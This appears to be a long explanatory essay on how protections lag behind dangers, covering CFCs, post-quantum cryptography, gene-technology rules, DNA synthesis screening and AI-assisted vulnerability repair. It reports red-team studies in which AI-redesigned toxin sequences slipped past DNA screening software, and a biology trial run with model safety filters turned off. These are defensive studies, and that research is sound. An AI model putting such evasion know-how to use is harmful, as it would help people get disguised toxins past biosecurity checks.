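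That estimate probably understates Germany's effect, since the factories that served German buyers went on to supply everyone else, and lower prices brought in customers who would otherwise have waited. It also assumes that other governments would have kept subsidizing solar power without Germany. Without any subsidies, the early market would have been limited to satellites, remote equipment and a few enthusiasts. Public money probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years, perhaps decades, but we can't determine the exact number from the curve.

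Within a decade of the Montreal Protocol, the production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. Solar subsidies have not brought a similar fall in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, which were still at a record level in 2024 even though solar power has grown far faster than most forecasters expected. Part of the reason is that fossil fuels also run cars, furnaces and ships, so there is more to replace. But a cheaper substitute can also add to the total energy supply instead of replacing fossil fuels, whereas the ozone treaty limited CFCs directly.

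### No attacker on the other side

Both substitutes had human opponents. Chemical companies questioned the ozone science in newspaper advertisements and lobbied against regulation. They could delay the rules, but they couldn't make a new refrigerant stop working. Chlorine doesn't adapt to HFC-134a, and coal companies can study solar panels without forcing engineers to redesign them.

Partial protection also brought a roughly proportional benefit. If half the world's refrigerators stop leaking CFCs, emissions from refrigerators fall by about half. Secure locks on half the doors in a hotel don't offer the same proportional benefit, because a thief can go to the other half.

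The damage to the ozone layer built up over decades, and people could measure it, so governments could start with modest limits and tighten them as the evidence improved. People still nearly missed the signal. Instruments in Antarctica recorded the ozone loss from 1981, and Japanese scientists reported it in 1984 without recognising its significance, so the alarm came only in 1985. The damage is also slow to reverse because CFCs last for many decades in the atmosphere. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere to return to pre-1980 levels only around the middle of this century, more than seventy years after the first warning.

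## Encryption that resists quantum computers

People who design encryption, unlike those who design refrigerants, face opponents who adapt, but they still began building protection against quantum computers long before anyone could use one to break encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption behind most secure internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements in August 2024. Nobody has yet built a machine that could run Shor's attack on a real key, but the replacements may still come too late to protect some secrets.

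### What Shor's algorithm breaks

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that somebody may be tapping. Public-key encryption lets them do this with a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used version, that calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers. The product is public and in RSA-2048 has up to 617 digits, according to Farkas's *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (2026). Reading the messages requires the two primes, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful time.

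Shor turned the search for a number's prime factors into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and record the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49, and the numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50. The largest factors they share with 15 are 3 and 5 respectively, which are the prime factors of 15.

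The same steps work for a 617-digit number, though sometimes only after a few tries with different starting numbers. But the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow to its end. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can put the remainders for an enormous number of powers into a single combined state. It can't read out all of those remainders, but Shor found operations that make most of the wrong answers cancel, so that reading the qubits will probably reveal the length of the pattern.

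Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which uses a different one-way calculation and shorter keys. It doesn't break symmetric encryption, which scrambles the message itself once both computers have the key. NIST believes its approved symmetric methods are already strong enough, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Some public-key methods were also safe from Shor's algorithm. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed one that used error-correcting codes, but its keys were so large that hardly anyone adopted it. His method came sixteen years before Shor's algorithm, so the protection preceded the danger by the first of the four dates, when someone shows a thing to be possible.

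Shor could prove all this without a quantum computer. Building one is much harder, because the slightest disturbance can corrupt a qubit. Engineers have to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keep checking them for errors. Breaking today's keys would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, but hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Because such a machine is so hard to build, defenders have had decades of warning.

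### A competition to break the replacements

Governments were slow to act on the warning. In 2015, the US National Security Agency, which protects the government's classified networks, published guidance on preparing for quantum computers, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. NIST opened its competition for new algorithms the following year and accepted 69 designs for the first round. The competing teams published their designs in full and spent years trying to break one another's.

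NIST had picked four algorithms by July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022), and three of them became standards in August 2024. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* lists them as ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or software update. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, grids of points in hundreds of dimensions in which certain points are very hard to find. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics, and in March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, a backup for ML-KEM that relies on error-correcting codes. SLH-DSA and HQC could serve as replacements if someone found a flaw in the lattice-based methods.

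In 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a key-agreement scheme with unusually small keys, as a candidate for further study. Within weeks of that decision, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. They recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour, using one core of an ordinary processor and no quantum computer.

A milder case came in July 2026, during a second NIST competition for more signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in the lattice used by a candidate called HAWK. Researchers already knew that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find one. Anthropic said HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to stay equally secure, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew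 HAWK on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of them, Leo Ducas, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously.

No product in use depended on HAWK, so the break eliminated a candidate without affecting any users. The same discovery after ten years of adoption would have forced a second migration. SIKE is less reassuring, because its central idea had survived about eleven years of study before an attack broke it in an hour. Early testing catches many insecure designs before they are adopted, but a design can survive a decade of testing and still be insecure.

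### Attacks on the finished standards

Testing continued after NIST published the standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack, produced by an internal Claude research model, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of outside cryptographers assessed the attack the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

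The panel found that, at the sizes in use, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. Against even the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The attack matters for larger keys, because designers who strengthened these schemes by enlarging each lattice component would gain much less security than they had believed. The two standards instead get stronger by adding components of a fixed size. The panel expects the attack to improve but can't say whether the improvements will affect the standards.

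The panel still recommends migrating, because a far smaller quantum machine would break RSA. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. NIST compares a hybrid of old and new encryption to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agencies haven't published that discovery, so outsiders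 can't yet judge how serious it is.

### Mosca's inequality

An attacker who can tap a line today can record the encrypted traffic, store it, and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Trouble follows if

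x + y > z

where x is how long data must stay secret, y is how long migration takes, and z is how long it will be until a capable machine exists.

Suppose that in 2026 a hospital sends records that must stay secret for 15 years (x). It needs 8 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption (y), and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away (z). Then x + y = 23, which is 11 more than z. The hospital sends its last vulnerable record in 2034, and the quantum computer arrives in 2038, 11 years before that record can safely become public. Records sent since 2023 would also still be sensitive in 2038, so the exposed traffic covers the 11 years from 2023 to 2034.

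Migrating overnight would protect the records the hospital hasn't sent yet, but not those that someone has already copied. To protect them all, the hospital would have had to finish migrating in 2023, the year before NIST published the standards.

The example also shows that the protection lag is an incomplete measure for secrets unless x is added to it. With the replacement already usable, the hospital's rollout time is y and its remaining head start is z, so the lag is 8 − 12 = −4 years. Protection therefore comes first, four years before the attack is possible, but the hospital can still lose 11 years of records.

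x does not apply to digital signatures, because a forger needs a quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, and data recorded in 2026 would not help. Replacing them can therefore usually wait a little longer, except in devices whose makers built the checking key permanently into a chip.

### How large the machine has to be

The value of z is the hardest to estimate. Researchers keep finding ways to break RSA-2048 with a smaller machine, at least on paper:

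| Year of estimate | Design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Standard superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Standard superconducting | Under 1 million | Several days |
| 2026 | "Pinnacle" superconducting | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| 2026 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

The first drop, by a factor of about 20, is the most informative because it came from better algorithms and error correction under comparable assumptions about the hardware, as *Brace for impact* (2025) describes. An attacker could therefore have a working machine sooner even if qubits don't improve.

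The lowest figures assume hardware that may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that won't fit on a flat grid. The estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), from a team led by the French company Alice & Bob, assumes that its cat qubits never suffer one of the two main kinds of error. The company has so far kept a qubit free of that error for an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the average were about an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The largest array assembled so far holds 6,100 atoms, and it isn't a computer that could run the attack.

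Elliptic-curve keys look easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* estimates that breaking one would take fewer than half a million standard superconducting qubits, running for minutes. The paper withholds the details of its method but proves, without revealing them, that the method works. About three months later, in June 2026, other researchers openly published a method that needs comparable resources. For machines built from neutral atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives central estimates of 19,000 to 26,000 qubits for elliptic curves, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

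The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others say a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect one in the 2030s. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives a mainstream range of five to twenty years.

The first quantum computer able to break today's encryption probably wouldn't decrypt everything at once. Modern web connections use a fresh key for each session, so breaking one key exposes one session. The cat-qubit estimate is one hour per elliptic-curve key, so a machine running nonstop could break about 8,800 keys a year. Its owner would presumably start with diplomats and weapons laboratories rather than hospitals.

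### How long migration takes

NIST says in the road map it completed in October 2026 that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years (summarised in Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). If this change takes as long, counting from August 2024, it would finish between 2034 and 2044. If a quantum computer able to break current encryption arrived in 2030, the protection would come roughly 4 to 14 years late, before adding any time for stored secrets. If the computer arrived in 2040, the protection would come between 6 years before it and 4 years after.

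The official deadlines require a migration near the fast end of that range. NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. A June 2026 executive order and a White House budget office memo give the most sensitive federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace key-agreement methods and until the end of 2031 to replace signature methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

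Britain wants large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028, complete their priority upgrades by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. The European Union's road map sets a 2030 deadline for critical infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare have set a 2029 deadline for their own systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. One consultant interviewed for that article accused several large organisations of "quantum signalling".

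Progress is uneven. Browser makers and large web companies can update both ends of a connection through software, and by late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled already used quantum-resistant key agreement. Elsewhere the work is slow, as it is when organisations repair ordinary software, and many also don't know where they use encryption. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not adequately prepared, partly because they had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. Some devices can't be updated, so their owners have to replace them.

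### Why the defence could start early

Defenders knew what they had to protect against. Shor's algorithm works on a short list of mathematical problems, so designers could avoid those problems and leave symmetric encryption largely alone. They could also start before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break encryption, whereas the engineers who designed locks for nuclear warheads first needed to know how the warheads worked.

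Cryptographers also had a public test for candidate encryption schemes. Any mathematician could try to break one, and others could quickly check a claimed success. The test couldn't prove that a scheme was secure, but it let NIST discard weak designs without waiting for a real attack.

A few organisations could then turn the result into a common standard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre aligned its advice with NIST's choices, and a handful of companies control most browsers and operating systems. Most encryption is also software, so its replacements are easy to copy and spread. Sandberg recalls that the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code was so easy to carry across borders.

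Defenders had a long head start, however, because the attack needed a quantum computer that nobody could build. An attack that runs on ordinary computers, like the one on SIKE, gives defenders only the time between its discovery and its use. As AI models get better at mathematics, they may find more such attacks. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026, two weeks before publishing them.

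## Gene technology, from the 1975 Asilomar rules to AI-designed proteins

Biologists in the 1970s paused some gene-splicing work until they had agreed on safety rules, though they couldn't prove the work was dangerous the way cryptographers could prove that a large quantum computer would break their encryption. The work involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different species. In the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put genes for antibiotic resistance into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the new genes and became resistant. Biologists feared that someone using the same technique might accidentally make a common microbe that produced a toxin or caused cancer.

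### A pause before any accident

The biochemist Paul Berg's team had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the combined DNA got into the bacteria in people's intestines. Berg couldn't rule out a danger to his staff, so he put off some of his experiments. In July 1974 he and a group that included James Watson published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting had considered the risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

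In February 1975, about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists decided, despite some loud dissent, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American work, issued those rules in July 1976.

The rules set two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and a shower on the way out. For biological containment, riskier experiments had to use a safety technology, bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

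The NIH rules came three years after the 1973 experiment. The pause lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar meeting, and scientists then followed the meeting's provisional recommendations until NIH issued its rules. The most worrying experiments therefore went without any control for only about a year, when few laboratories could do them. By comparison, locks on nuclear warheads took 17 years. The biologists were faster largely because only a small group of professionals could create the danger, and most of the Americans among them depended on NIH funding. NIH could therefore enforce its rules by withholding grants, without waiting for a new law. The scientists also wanted to get back to work and preferred to write the rules themselves.

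The feared accidents never happened. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments in thirty years without any documented harm to public health. The sceptics who saw no danger in 1975 were apparently right, and NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. We therefore can't credit the rules with preventing a disaster. Asilomar shows that a research field can stop for a while without losing too much, at least when the field is small and little money depends on it. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which involve commercial interests and deeper moral disagreements.

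The meeting also left deliberate misuse off its agenda. Berg defends the omission by arguing that such uses were still far in the future and the immediate question was whether the planned experiments were safe. But the Soviet Union was then building a large secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979, and how officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax is lethal without gene splicing, and rules that NIH enforced through grants had no effect on a Soviet weapons plant.

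### DNA by mail order

In the 1970s a scientist who wanted a dangerous gene usually had to get it from the organism that carried it, so controlling samples of the organism also controlled the gene. Companies that make DNA to order weakened that control, because a customer can send them a text file of genetic letters and receive the matching DNA by post. In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer reported that it had made infectious poliovirus using DNA bought this way. This demonstrated the danger, although the team were trained virologists with a good laboratory.

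The main protection is screening, in which the company compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates anything suspicious. Some companies already did this in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common rules, and in 2010 the American government published voluntary guidance. A usable protection existed within about seven years of the poliovirus result. Wide use has taken far longer, because a company that screens pays for the checks and may lose customers to one that doesn't.

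The United States made screening of synthetic DNA purchases compulsory for some buyers only on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress.

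The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't cover researchers without federal money, and it doesn't apply outside the United States. It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds some of its key wording vague. The government told NIST to supervise the system but didn't give it enough money to do so.

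Congress could extend the requirement to every American customer, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that legislators have already written the text. Britain has had only guidance since 2024, though ministers are considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers (ChinaTalk, *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*). American rules may still have some effect abroad, since foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

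Screening is less effective when only some suppliers do it, since a buyer whom one company refuses can look for another. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030: more than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which suppliers don't. The second condition matters because, if 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker choosing blindly would face a check four times out of five, but screening would provide hardly any protection against an attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen.

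Even if suppliers meet that target, wide use will come 28 years after the poliovirus result. That gap probably overstates the danger, because very few people could have repeated the work in 2002 and hardly anyone seems to have tried. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people seriously attempting misuse may be close to zero. Twist's records don't cover orders from suppliers that don't screen, but the absence of any known attack with mail-order DNA also suggests that serious attempts are rare.

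### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. A gene is a set of instructions for a protein, and what the protein does depends largely on the shape it folds into. Quite different instructions can produce nearly the same shape. AI models that design proteins can write such alternative instructions, which is useful in medicine but could also disguise a toxin.

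In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether disguised toxins would pass DNA suppliers' screening. Two large suppliers failed to detect the first batch, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz and Wittmann told the industry consortium and federal biosecurity officials, and the companies that write screening software began working on a fix.

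The full results appeared in *Science* two years later, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The team used openly available AI models to design 76,080 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, mostly toxins, and sent the sequences to the developers of four screening programs. Without making any of the proteins, they used software to predict which versions were more likely to keep the original shape and so might still work.

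Before the updates, the programs recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One program flagged only about 23% of them, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). Most of the developers then updated their programs, which raised average detection to 72%. For the altered proteins judged more likely to work, the average was 97%, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

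The 97% figure is more useful because a disguised toxin that no longer works isn't a threat. If the two averages cover the same programs and designs, about nine in ten of the versions that the updated software missed came from the group less likely to work. But the software would still miss about 30 of every 1,000 designs in the group more likely to work, and nobody knows how many of those would be toxic if someone made them.

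Turning a design into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, as Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. A separate laboratory study tested part of that process on harmless stand-in proteins and suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software while keeping it functional. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and reports a harder test of the screening software. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and the developers of the other two had newer versions that did better.

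In this case defenders found the weakness and had a repair ready before they published it. They also held back the most sensitive data, and AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) explains that researchers must apply to an independent organisation to see it. But the AI models were public, so anyone with the right skills could have found the weakness before the repair. The repair also doesn't help at a supplier that doesn't screen or hasn't installed it.

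The updated software still depends on some resemblance to known sequences. If design tools learn to make working proteins with almost no such resemblance, screeners will have to predict what a sequence does. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found in July 2026 that early versions of function-predicting software existed but none was ready for use. Even so, an American standard was due to require suppliers to catch sequences by their function starting on 13 October. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

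### How much AI helps a novice

Screening matters more if AI models help untrained people do the laboratory work. Models score well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests can't show whether someone will keep cells alive or contaminate the dish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally block some answers turned off.

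On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, more of the AI group completed 21 of them. Combining the results, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

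So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size would worry most biosecurity officials.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who can better tell when a model is wrong. The trial may also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to obtain any materials.

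AI developers had already acted without clear proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. The company hadn't shown that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The trial doesn't show that either company was wrong, because an effect at the top of the range the trial left plausible would be serious.

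Safeguards on a company's own service don't protect against an open-weight model that someone runs privately. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking the American government to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Screening works the same way whichever model helped with the design, which probably explains some of its appeal to people who build models.

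### What AI has added to defence so far

The evidence for AI in biological defence is mostly laboratory results and promises, and many defences that already work need little AI.

| Protection | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Testing sewage for known pathogens | In use in many countries |
| Screening software updated against AI redesign | In use at some DNA suppliers |
| Sequencing everything in a sample to find unknown pathogens | Mostly pilot projects |
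| AI-designed proteins that bind to influenza or the COVID-19 virus | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
| A vaccine within 100 days of a new pandemic threat | An international goal |

Sewage testing can detect outbreaks early. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before they knew of any case of paralysis, and they offered children an extra vaccine dose. Early detection helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak twelve days sooner means one-eighth as many cases when the response begins.

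That test worked because officials knew to look for polio. To find an unknown or engineered virus, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and pick out whatever is new or spreading unusually fast. AI could help with that sorting, but someone still has to collect samples in enough places to catch an outbreak early.

Protein design also has defensive uses. Some groups have designed proteins that stick to influenza or the virus that causes COVID-19, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* suggests that these proteins could capture a pathogen for testing or become treatments. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses could lead to treatments for bacterial infections, but they also show that AI can now help design a complete virus.

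Laboratory automation is also dual-use. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein. The cost of the ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. Cheaper protein production would help vaccine makers, but a laboratory that needs fewer skilled workers could also remove part of the difficulty that stopped most novices in the trial. That barrier hasn't disappeared, because people still had to keep the Ginkgo laboratory running.

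AI developers have also begun funding defence directly. In late 2025 OpenAI invested in two start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, that aim to use AI against biological threats. These investments may turn out to be important, but funding comes before a working product, which would then have to reach the people at risk.

### Why a quick design doesn't mean a quick vaccine

Design took up only a small part of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and NIH had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January.

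| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From published genome to vaccine design | 2 |
| From design to first volunteer | 63 |
| From first volunteer to American authorisation | 277 |
| Total | 342 |

A tool that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The design was quick partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

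The last stage was long because the usual way to find out whether a vaccine works is to wait for people to catch the disease. Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and counted who fell ill. Of the 196 cases in the main analysis, 185 were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. The groups were similar in size, so the vaccine was about 94% effective. Designing a vaccine faster doesn't make those cases appear sooner. Moderna also had to watch for side effects, which matter more for a vaccine than for most medicines because healthy people take it.

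These trials were already fast by historical standards. Researchers overlapped stages that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, only about half the world's population had completed a first course of vaccination by the end of 2021. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received at least one dose.

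AI could still save more than two days. A better design might be more likely to pass its trials, and a failed first candidate can set developers back many months. Researchers might also design vaccines against whole families of viruses and test their safety before an outbreak, which would move some of the slow work to a time when delays don't kill people. But those vaccines would still need trials and factories, and so far computer design hasn't removed the wait. South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle, in June 2022, when most South Koreans had already received other vaccines.

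An attacker also has to do slow physical work, but much less of it, because a contagious virus copies itself and travels with the people it infects. Each dose of vaccine has to be made in a factory, often kept cold in transit, and delivered to someone who can inject it. Biological defences can therefore arrive too late even if AI helps both sides equally with design.

Some protections avoid most of this delay because they don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Good masks and cleaner indoor air work against many airborne germs, and both can be in place before an outbreak. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. A hospital that bought reusable respirators this year would have some protection against an airborne virus that nobody has designed yet, but few hospitals have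 a commercial reason to buy them.

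## Software flaws: finding and repairing them with AI

Repairing software takes much less of the slow physical work that delays a vaccine. Once a developer has corrected a program, the correction can be copied to another million computers with almost no extra work. AI models can also help write corrections, but so far they have sped up the search for flaws much more than the repairs. People have yet to check most of the possible flaws that AI models found in one large search in 2026.

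### Why an attacker can stop early

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets somebody misuse it. Anthropic's public list (2026) includes a typical one from OpenSC, free software for smart cards. The code copied text into a 32-byte space without checking that it would fit, so longer text would spill into neighbouring memory. With some flaws of this kind, an attacker can take control of the program by choosing the extra text carefully.

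Getting rid of such a flaw takes six steps:

1. Find it: someone notices suspicious code or makes the program crash.
2. Confirm it: someone reproduces the problem and checks that an attacker could reach it.
3. Report it: the finder privately tells the people who maintain the program.
4. Write a patch, which is a correction to the code.
5. Test the patch, in case it breaks something else or leaves part of the flaw open.
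6. Install it on every computer that runs the program.

An attacker also has to find and confirm the flaw, but then only needs to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The attacker doesn't need a maintainer's attention or anyone's permission, and one flaw may be enough.

Faster searching therefore helps attackers more than defenders if nothing else changes. Suppose finding a flaw takes 20 days. An attacker needs 10 more days to confirm it and write an exploit, and defenders need 100 more to finish the other five steps. The attack then takes 30 days and the repair takes 120. If AI cuts the search to 2 days, the attack takes 12 days (60% less) and the repair takes 102 (15% less). Defenders need AI to speed up the later steps too.

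A patch can help attackers for a while. Open-source code is public, so they can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Until a hospital installs the patch, its release may put the hospital in more danger.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested how many of these steps a machine could do alone. In its AI Cyber Challenge, seven finalist teams built systems that combined AI models with older testing tools to find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024).

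DARPA gives higher percentages in its written results, 86% found and 68% patched. Both fit the same counts of 54 flaws found and 43 patched if the total is 63, so the organisers may have left seven planted flaws out of that calculation. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, but none of the six in C programs, CyberScoop reported. This gap is serious because much of the internet's basic software is written in C. The maintainers of one of the C programs found and patched the flaw themselves at about the same time, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

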